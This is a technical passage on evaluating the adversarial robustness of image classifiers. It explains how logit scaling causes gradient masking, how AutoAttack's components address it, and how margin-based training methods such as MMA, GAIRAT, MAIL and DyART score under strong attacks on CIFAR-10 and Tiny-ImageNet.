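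$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x f_y+p_j\,\nabla_x f_j,\qquad p_j\approx 1-p_y=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit gap between the true class and the rival. In exact arithmetic the gap changes only the length of this gradient, and l-infinity PGD uses only the sign of each entry. Computers usually run networks in single precision, though, which keeps about seven significant digits.

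| Logit gap | $1-p_y$ | Gradient in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | Both terms survive, so the signs are correct |
| 20 | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | The true class's term becomes zero and the rival's survives |
| 100 | $3.7\times10^{-44}$ | The true class's term is zero and the rival's is usually lost as well |

At a gap of 5, the gradient is about 150 times smaller than the gradient of the logit difference, which does PGD no harm.

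At a gap of 20, $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, as it does for any gap above about 17. The attack then changes the input to raise the rival's logit, without accounting for the effect on the true class's logit. Suppose increasing a pixel value raises the rival's logit at a rate of 1 and the true class's at a rate of 3. The attack increases the pixel value, which widens the gap, when it should decrease it.

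At a gap of 100, the rival's term is far below $1.2\times10^{-38}$, the smallest number that single precision stores with full accuracy. Backpropagation multiplies it by other small numbers, so most entries of the gradient become exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD does not change those pixels and the image seems robust.

Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 20 turns a gap of 5 between two logits into a gap of 100 but leaves every margin unchanged. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports this scaling problem in a network trained for *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (Atzmon, Haim and colleagues, 2019). The loss gradient was zero at almost every pixel, so 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made the attack work much better.

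### The logit-scaling attack on GAIRAT

An attack can also fail because the logits are too small. GAIRAT gives almost no weight to images that withstand most of the PGD steps, so training does little to separate their logits further. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj et al., 2021) tested whether the scale of the logits kept PGD from finding adversarial examples. The modified attack multiplied the logits by a constant $\alpha$ before the softmax and left the classifier unchanged. The constant can't change the predicted label, so any adversarial example that this attack finds also fools the original network.

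The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, with and without $\alpha=10$. Friendly adversarial training trains on perturbed images that the network only just gets wrong.

| Training | PGD, 20 steps | Same, logits × 10 | PGD, 40 steps and 5 restarts | Same, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
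| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

GAIRAT leads standard adversarial training by 7 points under ordinary 20-step PGD, but trails it by 2.8 points when the attacker can choose the better scale for each network.

The exact differences are uncertain because the unscaled figures come from the original papers, while the scaled ones come from Hitaj and colleagues, who retrained GAIRAT without its extra training data. The direction of the differences is more certain. When Hitaj and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 100, the attack was strongest at 10 for GAIRAT and at 1 for the other two methods.

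Hitaj and colleagues say that scaling the logits restores the gradient, and they compare this with the rescaling experiment of Croce and Hein. But that experiment divided the logits, and multiplying them makes the gradient more likely to round to zero. A better explanation may be that small logits spread the gradient over too many rivals. Suppose the nearest rival trails the true class by 0.1 and the other eight trail by 0.3. The nearest rival then has only 13% of the weight that cross-entropy puts on the nine rivals, so PGD's steps depend mostly on classes that are farther behind. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises that share to 48%. This would also explain why Wang and colleagues found GAIRAT weak against the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose loss includes only the nearest rival.

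Rounding can explain the opposite result for standard adversarial training. Multiplying the logits by 10 turns a gap of 2 into 20 and a gap of 10 into 100, so an attack that worked before loses part or all of its gradient to rounding.

Adding steps didn't expose the problem. According to Hitaj and colleagues, 200 PGD steps with a very small step size barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy.

### What each part of AutoAttack repairs

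Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks that fail in different circumstances. An image counts as robust only if none of the four causes the network to misclassify it. AutoAttack doesn't need to be tuned for each network, which removes one common source of weak evaluations.

The first attack, Auto-PGD (APGD), replaces PGD's fixed step size with one that shrinks when progress stalls. With ordinary PGD, the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so running more of them adds little. APGD starts with a step of twice the perturbation budget. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and that check left the step size unchanged. The large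 early steps explore the permitted region, and the small later ones search around the best point. A momentum term carries over part of the previous move.

This version still climbs cross-entropy, so large logits can defeat it. The second attack therefore runs APGD on the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). If $f_{(1)}\ge f_{(2)}\ge f_{(3)}$ are the three highest logits, the loss is

$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{f_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}f_j(x)}{f_{(1)}(x)-f_{(3)}(x)}.$$

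With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class correct, the DLR loss is $-2/4=-0.5$. Multiplying the logits by 20 gives $-40/80$, the same value. The loss lies between $-1$ and 0 for a correctly classified image and turns positive when the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner loss is the numerator alone. It also avoids the softmax, but it scales with the logits. In Croce and Hein's comparison, it was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better.

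Changing the loss strengthened the attack more than changing the step size did. Across 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under APGD with cross-entropy, and 48.53% under APGD with DLR.

An untargeted attack tends to chase whichever rival is ahead, even if another class has a closer boundary. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted DLR loss, which replaces the leading rival in the numerator with a chosen class $t$ and changes the denominator slightly:

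$$-\frac{f_y(x)-f_t(x)}{f_{(1)}(x)-\tfrac12\big(f_{(3)}(x)+f_{(4)}(x)\big)}.$$

On CIFAR-10, the targeted DLR attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes. For MMA-32, untargeted DLR with five restarts left 50.26% accuracy, while the targeted version left 41.74%. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the difference was only 1.75 points. MMA training searches for the boundary with untargeted PGD, so it may push back the boundaries that this search finds and leave others nearby. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mądry and colleagues also trained with untargeted PGD.

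The third attack is FAB, again with nine targets. It follows the gradients of the logits instead of the gradient of cross-entropy, so the scale of the logits doesn't affect it.

The fourth attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes to the image and evaluates them using the network's output scores, with a limit of 5,000 queries per image. It can therefore succeed where the gradient is useless, for example because the network's output is discontinuous.

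Three defences show why the ensemble needs all these parts. The first is Atzmon and colleagues' network with oversized logits. The second comes from *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2020). The third, from *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao and colleagues, 2020), has a discontinuous output.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | All four |
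|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Any of the three gradient-based attacks would have been adequate for the first network. On the last network, FAB found nothing and Square was the strongest attack.

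Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. They still recommend it only as a minimum test for new defences, because a stronger attack can lower accuracy further. When they ran Square with 10,000 queries and ten restarts on the network of Xiao and colleagues, accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images, less than half of AutoAttack's figure.

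### What an evaluation should contain

An adaptive attack is designed around the ways a particular defence might make the search fail. For a network trained to enlarge margins, the logit scale is an obvious possible cause, so at least one attack should use a loss that doesn't depend on it, such as DLR. Varying $\alpha$ in the cross-entropy loss is a simple extra check. The attack should also target every rival class, or at least the leading ones if there are hundreds.

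The evaluation also needs a minimum-norm attack, because margin training aims to increase the distance to the decision boundary. This attack should differ from the search used in training. DyART trains with FAB, for example, so a large FAB distance on a DyART network could mean that the network has learned to make FAB miss nearby boundary points. DDN or the Carlini-Wagner attack would be a more independent test in l2.

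Increasing the number of steps and restarts until the accuracy stops falling can reveal an unfinished search. It helps to repeat this with several step sizes, because a plateau at one step size is weak evidence that the search is finished, as GAIRAT shows. Croce and Hein found networks on which PGD did best with an extremely large step, twice the budget. They think the attack then works more like a random search, which suggests that the local gradients are misleading.

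Gomes lists three signs from earlier work that an attack may be missing nearby boundaries: a gradient-free attack beats gradient-based ones, accuracy doesn't fall as the budget grows, or an attack with an unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified. With pixels from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

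One network that Gomes tested, trained by adversarial interpolation, kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 70.0% at 16/255. Even with no limit on the perturbation size, PGD left 4% of images correctly classified. AutoAttack at 8/255 reduced the network's accuracy to 39%.

GAIRAT passes all three checks. For a version trained with extra data, Gomes reports 66.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, 38.5% at 16/255 and zero with no limit on the perturbation, and a gradient-free attack was weaker than PGD. AutoAttack still lowered accuracy at 8/255 by another 8 points. These checks can expose gradient masking, but passing them doesn't show that an attack has found the nearby boundaries.

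Gomes also proposes measurements that take less computation, including the average size of the loss gradient and the angle between the gradient at the image and the direction that PGD eventually takes. A large angle means the local gradient is a poor guide. These measurements can't replace an attack, because they don't give a perturbation that bounds the margin.

The choice of attack also matters when selecting a network. In the 2025 experiments in *Does simple trump complex?*, the networks with the highest scores under APGD on cross-entropy included the one that fell from 49.26% to 0.13%. Choosing the best score under one attack favours both networks with large margins and networks where that attack misses nearby boundaries. Running a stronger attack on a few hundred validation images would help distinguish the two kinds.

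AutoAttack was still in use in 2026, for instance in Johnson and Rim's experiments. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) repeats an earlier argument that finding the most adversarial example doesn't require as much computation as AutoAttack uses, and also describes the Minimum Margin attack. A faster attack is useful during development, but in the final test of a margin-trained network, AutoAttack's extra computation protects against several different failures.

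### How MMA's own evaluation compares

Ding and colleagues tested their networks more thoroughly than many papers of the time.

| Test | What the MMA evaluation included | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Loss less affected by logit scale | Carlini-Wagner loss in half of the PGD runs | Targeted attacks |
| Minimum-norm attack | Carlini-Wagner and DDN, both in l2 | Any such attack on the l-infinity networks |
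| Gradient-free attack | SPSA on 100 test images | The other 9,900 images |
| Steps and restarts | 100 steps, with 10 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on MNIST | A test of whether more would lower accuracy |
| Large budgets | Up to 32/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on MNIST | A budget of 0.5 on MNIST |

Perturbations transferred from other networks brought the total to 320 attacks per image for the l-infinity networks on CIFAR-10. The large-budget test on CIFAR-10 is reassuring because MMA-32's accuracy falls to 0.81% at 32/255. On MNIST, the largest budget tested, 0.4, is too small to force accuracy to collapse, and the MMA network still classifies 85.24% of digits correctly at that budget.

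SPSA estimates the gradient from changes in the network's output under small random perturbations. Ding and colleagues ran it for 100 iterations with 2,048 samples each, or about 200,000 samples per image, which is probably why they used so few images. They applied it to all their l-infinity MMA networks and found no adversarial example for any image on which PGD had failed. They took this as evidence against gradient masking.

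Finding no such example in 100 images is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. On MNIST, the sample was probably too small. The later Square attack reduced the MMA network's accuracy to 91.42%, compared with 92.59% under all the PGD attacks combined, so at least 1.2% of all images withstood PGD but not Square. Even an attack as strong as Square would have had about a 30% chance of finding none of these images in a random sample of 100. Square also beat the gradient-based attacks on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, so this weakness isn't specific to MMA training.

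SPSA found nothing new on CIFAR-10 because it was too weak to find the boundaries that PGD had missed. Sample size can't explain the result. MMA-32 kept 50.20% accuracy under white-box PGD but only 41.74% under a later targeted DLR attack, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for at least 8% of images. If SPSA had been as strong as the targeted attack, the chance of it finding nothing new in 100 random images would have been about 1 in 7,000.

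Running a different gradient-free attack on every image might not have revealed the problem either. Square left MMA-32 with 55.53% accuracy on the full test set, which is higher than its accuracy under PGD. Following the network's gradients did lead to the missing adversarial examples once the attack targeted the right class, so Ding and colleagues may have been right to doubt gradient masking and still have overestimated the margins.

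## What margin-trained networks score under strong attacks

Xu and colleagues trained MMA, GAIRAT, MAIL and DyART networks with the same architecture and data and tested them with AutoAttack. In their main CIFAR-10 comparison, only DyART beat standard adversarial training at a perturbation size of 8/255, by 1.5 percentage points. Networks trained with losses built on the linearized distance do far worse, and *Does simple trump complex?* found that they had almost no robustness at 8/255.

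### Taking DyART apart

*Does simple trump complex?* examines which parts of DyART make its networks robust by adding them to the loss of Elsayed and colleagues. Every network is a VGG-16 trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, with another 5,000 kept for choosing settings. The paper's version of the loss covers only the distance at the input to the highest-scoring rival class, without the hidden-layer distances that Elsayed and colleagues also enlarged. The experiments leave out averaging the weights over training and adding synthetic images, both of which the original DyART experiments used.

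For each variant, they selected one network for clean accuracy and another for accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy, an improved version of PGD and one of AutoAttack's four attacks. The table shows the networks selected for APGD accuracy and, for DyART, also the one selected for clean accuracy. All attacks have a budget of 8/255.

| Training loss | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
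| Cross-entropy only | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Linearized distance | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Same, after a burn-in on clean images | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| Same, with burn-in and exponential cost, weight 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| Same, with burn-in and exponential cost, weight 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| FAB distance | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| FAB distance to the soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
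| DyART, selected for clean accuracy | 84.89% | 18.77% | 0.01% |
| DyART, selected for APGD accuracy | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The researchers conclude that burn-in and the exponential cost both help, but these gains appear almost only under APGD. Under AutoAttack, accuracy is 0% with or without burn-in, and the exponential cost lets the network classify just 13 more of the 10,000 test images correctly. APGD misses adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds, so the fall in APGD accuracy from 14.29% to 5.40% with FAB's distance estimate needn't mean that the network became less robust. APGD may have missed fewer adversarial examples.

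These losses may have increased the margins despite the zeros. A network whose margins had all grown from 1/255 to 7/255 would still score zero at 8/255. A minimum-norm attack would have measured such growth, but the researchers didn't run one.

Xu and colleagues suspect that DyART owes its score to its more accurate margin gradient, which it computes at the boundary point instead of at the image. Every variant without that gradient fails, which fits this idea. But DyART differs from the closest variant, the one with FAB distances to the soft boundary, in at least three other ways: it uses the exponential cost, gives the margin term a weight of 1,000 instead of 25, and applies that term only to correctly classified images. Xu and colleagues also discard boundary points that fail a check on whether they are locally nearest. Isolating the gradient's effect would require training DyART with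 the shortcut gradient of Elsayed and colleagues and leaving everything else unchanged.

The DyART network with 84.89% clean accuracy kept only 0.01% under AutoAttack, even though it was trained with the same loss and margin gradient. This is evidence that the gradient alone doesn't explain robustness. The researchers varied only the learning rate and batch size when searching for DyART settings, so an accurate gradient evidently doesn't protect against a poor choice of these.

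Separate results for each of AutoAttack's attacks would also help explain why the other networks failed, but the researchers report them only for APGD on cross-entropy. If the targeted attack on the logit ratio succeeded, oversized logits would be a likely cause of the one network's fall from 49.26% to 0.13%, because the shortcut gradient keeps pushing the logits up and a weight of 1,000 pushes them harder. If only the gradient-free Square attack succeeded, the problem would be the gradients themselves.

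DyART's 33.24% is hard to judge because the researchers didn't train a VGG-16 with standard adversarial training for comparison. It is 21 points below DyART's score on a wide residual network. Xu and colleagues found that DyART needs gradient clipping, a cap on the size of each update, to train stably with batch normalization. *Does simple trump complex?* used batch normalization and doesn't mention clipping, so a lack of clipping may account for some of the difference.

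### Published scores and re-tests

The next table compares published scores with AutoAttack results from Croce and Hein, RobustBench and Xu and colleagues. WRN-28-10 is a wide residual network with 28 layers and ten times the basic width. "Retrained" marks networks that Xu and colleagues trained for comparison with DyART. The budget is 8/255, except for TRADES and the GAIRAT network with extra data, where it is 0.031.

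| Network | Architecture | Extra images | Clean | Original evaluation | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | None | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| MMA-32 | WRN-28-4 | None | 84.36% | 47.18% | 41.44% |
| MMA-32, retrained | WRN-28-10 | None | 83.22% | – | 44.02% |
| GAIRAT | WRN-28-10 | Real | 89.36% | – | 59.64% |
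| GAIRAT, retrained | WRN-28-10 | None | 86.59% | – | 38.16% |
| MAIL with TRADES, retrained | WRN-28-10 | None | 83.96% | – | 50.14% |
| DyART | WRN-28-10 | None | 85.55% | – | 54.69% |
| DyART | WRN-28-10 | 10 million synthetic | 93.69% | – | 63.89% |

MMA-32 lost 5.74 points in the re-test, compared with 3.00 for the method of Mądry and colleagues and 3.35 for TRADES. The targeted versions of APGD and FAB caused nearly all of the drop.

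The MMA network for l2 perturbations held up much better. Its accuracy at a budget of 0.5 fell only from 66.18% to 66.09%, and targeting each rival class separately lowered APGD's result by 0.44 points, compared with 8.52 for the l-infinity network. MMA training therefore doesn't always make adversarial examples as hard for untargeted attacks to find as they are on MMA-32.

GAIRAT scores 59.64% on RobustBench with a network trained on extra images. The next entry on the leaderboard, from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), has the same architecture, also used extra data, and scores 59.53% with slightly higher clean accuracy. The extra data can therefore account for almost the entire GAIRAT score. The GAIRAT network retrained without the extra images scores 38.16%, lower than the roughly 43% that Hitaj and colleagues measured after rescaling the logits.

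MAIL has no entry on RobustBench, but Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves. For two training methods, they compared weights based on GAIRAT's step counts with weights based on their own probability margins, which they computed on the perturbed images.

| Training method and weights | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, step counts | 82.26% | 54.14% | 36.32% |
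| Standard adversarial training, probability margins | 83.15% | 55.25% | 44.10% |
| TRADES, step counts | 78.52% | 51.67% | 44.40% |
| TRADES, probability margins | 80.49% | 53.67% | 50.60% |

Probability margins are the better weights under strong attacks, by 7.8 points with standard adversarial training and 6.2 with TRADES. PGD shows gains of only 1.1 and 2.0 points, and it ranks the two training methods in the wrong order. PGD still overstates MAIL's robust accuracy by 11 points with standard adversarial training, where the weights concentrate most heavily on misclassified images, and by 3 points with TRADES, where the weights are gentler. The retrained MAIL network scores 50.14%, close to the 50.60% that Wang and colleagues found with TRADES.

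RobustBench lists 63.89% accuracy for DyART with synthetic images, the same figure that Xu and colleagues report. The leaderboard's column for the lowest accuracy under any known attack also shows 63.89% for DyART.

### Equal architecture, several budgets

Per-example methods should have their largest advantage when the attacker's budget differs from the one used in standard adversarial training. Xu and colleagues tested this with AutoAttack at five budgets on WRN-28-10 networks trained without extra data. The last column is the average margin, in units of 1/255, calculated from the other columns with the trapezoid rule. It counts margins above 16/255 as 16/255 and misclassified images as zero.

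| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.65% | 79.08% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 32.94% | 16.12% | 8.3 |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 77.69% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 36.65% | 21.59% | 8.6 |
| MMA-32 | 83.22% | 74.24% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 26.45% | 13.78% | 7.3 |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 76.72% | 64.64% | 38.16% | 19.01% | 7.55% | 6.8 |
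| MAIL with TRADES | 83.96% | 77.65% | 69.11% | 50.14% | 31.57% | 16.98% | 8.1 |
| DyART | 85.55% | 79.21% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% | 8.6 |

MMA-32 does worse than standard adversarial training at every budget and on clean images. Its average margin is also 1/255 smaller, even though MMA training is meant to enlarge it. In tests by Ding and colleagues, MMA-32 led PGD-8 by 6.6 points at 16/255, but here it trails standard adversarial training by 2.3 points. The reversal comes partly from the stronger attack and partly from better adversarial training, which scores 16.12% at that budget under AutoAttack, compared with 12.33% for PGD-8 under Ding and colleagues' weaker attacks.

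Xu and colleagues trained MMA-32 to compare it with their own method and may not have found its best settings. Their MMA-32 network does score 2.6 points higher than the published one at 8/255, but it is also 2.5 times as wide.

GAIRAT has the highest clean accuracy in the table and the lowest robust accuracy at budgets of 8/255 and above. MAIL's weights lower the robust accuracy of TRADES by 4 points at 8/255 and by less at smaller budgets, but raise its clean accuracy by 1 point.

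DyART's advantage over standard adversarial training grows from 0.1 points at a perturbation budget of 2/255 to 4.7 points at 16/255, with almost the same clean accuracy. This is odd, because DyART is supposed to favour small margins. Compared with TRADES, DyART is 2.6 points more accurate on clean images and 0.4 points more accurate at 8/255, but 0.9 points less accurate at 12/255. Their average margins are about equal, so DyART's advantage over TRADES is mainly higher accuracy on clean images and at small budgets.

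These differences are small compared with the effect of other training choices. Xu and colleagues averaged the weights during training, used a smooth activation function and stopped early to prevent robust overfitting. Their network scored 53.20% with standard adversarial training, while Mądry and colleagues' network, which has more layers, scored 44.04%. When Xu and colleagues replaced batch normalization with group normalization and trained for 100 epochs instead of 200, standard adversarial training fell to 46.27% and DyART to 50.03%. DyART's lead grew from 1.5 to 3.8 points, so the size of its lead also depends on the training recipe. With this second recipe, MAIL with TRADES also beat standard adversarial training, scoring 48.64%, but TRADES alone scored 49.29%.

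DyART scores best at every perturbation budget on Tiny-ImageNet with an 18-layer residual network. The comparison includes MART, which treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.09% | 38.82% | 30.18% | 16.46% | 7.74% | 3.05% |
| TRADES | 46.68% | 37.84% | 29.85% | 16.76% | 8.97% | 4.43% |
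| MART | 45.51% | 36.68% | 29.15% | 17.79% | 9.91% | 5.31% |
| DyART | 49.71% | 39.30% | 30.69% | 18.02% | 10.08% | 5.65% |

The lead over MART at 8/255 is only 0.23 points, but DyART classifies 4.2 points more of the clean images correctly.

With a 20-step boundary search, DyART takes about twice as long to train as standard adversarial training or TRADES. On an 18-layer network, Xu and colleagues measured 1,171 milliseconds per update for DyART, 531 for standard adversarial training and 573 for TRADES. Using ten search steps reduces DyART's time to 743 milliseconds. Xu and colleagues don't compare the methods at equal training time, which would be a fair test for anyone with a fixed computing budget.

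### Whether favouring small margins helps

With $\alpha=3$, DyART's exponential cost gives small margins only a slight priority if the exponent uses the 0-to-1 pixel scale. Xu and colleagues also trained DyART with $\alpha=0$, which removes the priority. The cost formula is undefined at $\alpha=0$, but its slope becomes $-1$ for every image whose margin is below the threshold $r_0$, so the cost is linear there. Here are seven of their twelve CIFAR-10 settings, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the margin term.

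| $\alpha$ | $r_0$ | $\lambda$ | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16/255 | 1,000 | 85.10% | 71.67% | 54.78% | 21.55% |
| 3 | 16/255 | 1,000 | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |
| 8 | 16/255 | 1,000 | 86.36% | 72.29% | 53.93% | 20.08% |
| 8 | 16/255 | 3,000 | 86.05% | 72.24% | 54.24% | 20.52% |
| 3 | 20/255 | 400 | 84.51% | 70.65% | 54.24% | 22.95% |
| 0 | 20/255 | 1,000 | 82.23% | 69.48% | 54.82% | 24.80% |
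| 5 | 32/255 | 500 | 81.52% | 68.03% | 53.50% | 26.30% |

At 8/255, the linear cost does as well as the exponential one. As expected, a stronger priority raises accuracy on clean images and at small budgets but lowers it at large budgets. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 increases clean accuracy by 1.3 points and lowers accuracy at 16/255 by 1.5 points. Tripling $\lambda$ restores only part of that loss, so a larger $\alpha$ does more than reduce the overall weight of the margin term.

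Setting $\alpha=3$ has little effect, which also suggests that the exponent measures margins on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. If it used multiples of 8/255, an image with a margin of 12/255 would have almost no weight, and the results should differ much more from those of a linear cost.

The threshold has a larger effect than the exponent. Raising $r_0$ from 16/255 to 32/255, with some changes to other settings, increases accuracy at 16/255 by about 5 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. With a threshold of 20/255 and $\lambda=400$, DyART is within 0.1 points of TRADES at 4/255 and 8/255, and beats it by 1.6 points on clean images and 1.4 at 16/255. However, Xu and colleagues list only one TRADES setting, and TRADES also has a parameter that trades clean accuracy for robustness.

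Across all twelve settings, accuracy at 8/255 ranges from 53.50% to 54.82%. Every setting beats standard adversarial training, but only half beat TRADES.

The case for the exponential cost is stronger on Tiny-ImageNet. With a threshold of 32/255, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 5 increases clean accuracy from 46.19% to 49.71%, while accuracy under 8/255 attacks stays at 18.0%. Lowering the threshold to 24/255 with a linear cost achieves more than half of this gain, with 48.27% accuracy on clean images and 18.00% under attack.

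Linear DyART and MMA training both use a linear margin loss. On the same architecture, linear DyART scores 54.78% at 8/255 and the retrained MMA-32 scores 44.02%. Neither method prioritizes small margins, so that priority can't explain the difference. Linear DyART also differs from MMA-32 in its boundary search, lower threshold, checks on boundary points and division by the size of the input gradient. The division makes its margin gradient exact, so this comparison is compatible with the explanation in *Does simple trump complex?*, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient either.

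### The gap to the top of the leaderboard

In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for l-infinity attacks had no entries from 2025 or 2026. A WRN-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 still ranked first, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. They trained it on 300 million synthetic images. DyART with 10 million synthetic images ranked 18th, and MMA-32 ranked 84th.

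DyART without extra images is 19 points below the leader, and other results on the leaderboard help explain the difference.

| Network | Synthetic images | AutoAttack | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| DyART, WRN-28-10 | None | 54.69% | – |
| DyART, WRN-28-10 | 10 million | 63.89% | 9.2 |
| Adversarial training, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 3.4 |
| Adversarial training, WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 3.4 |
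| Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 73.71% | 3.0 |

Adding synthetic images closes almost half of DyART's gap to the leader, although that run also lasted 1,200 epochs instead of 200. The step from 63.89% to 67.31% changes the training method but also doubles the number of synthetic images. Xu and colleagues point out that they didn't tune DyART for the larger dataset and that earlier work with synthetic data used more epochs. Even if all 3.4 points came from a better method, data and model size would account for most of the 19-point gap.

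Data and size change together in the last two rows, but other entries help separate their effects. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) has four networks on RobustBench. Its WRN-70-16 scores 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with additional real images, a gain of 8.7 points. Its WRN-28-10 scores 62.76% with the additional images, so the larger network adds 3.1 points. Without extra data, going from WRN-34-20 to WRN-70-16 adds only 0.3 points. In two 2021 papers that used the same number of synthetic images for both sizes, going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 adds 3.5 and 2.7 points. Extra data therefore seem to add about 9 points and the larger network about 3.

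*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) lists WRN-70-16 at 267 million parameters, roughly seven times as many as WRN-28-10. A redesigned network in the paper, with 147 million parameters, scored 61.10%, compared with 60.07% for the best earlier result in the same chart, so a network's design matters as well as its size.

DyART compares better when clean accuracy is also considered. Trained with synthetic images, it classifies 93.69% of clean images correctly, which matches the much larger leading network and is 1.3 points higher than the WRN-28-10 with 67.31% robust accuracy. DyART's training may have reached a different balance between clean and robust accuracy, and a larger $\lambda$ or threshold might bring it closer to the WRN-28-10. The synthetic images raised DyART's accuracy by 11.0 points under attacks of size 4/255 but only 2.1 points at 16/255, where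 the cost function stops rewarding larger margins.

The training method explains more of the gap for MMA-32, whose published network scores 32 points below the leader. Xu and colleagues gained 2.6 points by retraining it as a WRN-28-10, but standard adversarial training on that architecture scores another 9.2 points higher. More data and a larger network would probably raise MMA's score too, but the leaderboard has no AutoAttack result for such a network.

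The leaderboard also includes HAT, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's method for limiting excess margin. With a million synthetic images, its WRN-28-10 scores 60.97% under attack and 88.16% on clean images. A network from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), with the same architecture and number of synthetic images, scores 60.73% and 87.33%. With an 18-layer network, HAT scores 57.09% under attack and 86.86% on clean images, which is 0.4 and 3.3 points higher than the other method. These results support the claim that adversarial training enlarges some margins more than robustness at 8/255 requires, though the two methods may differ in other training details.
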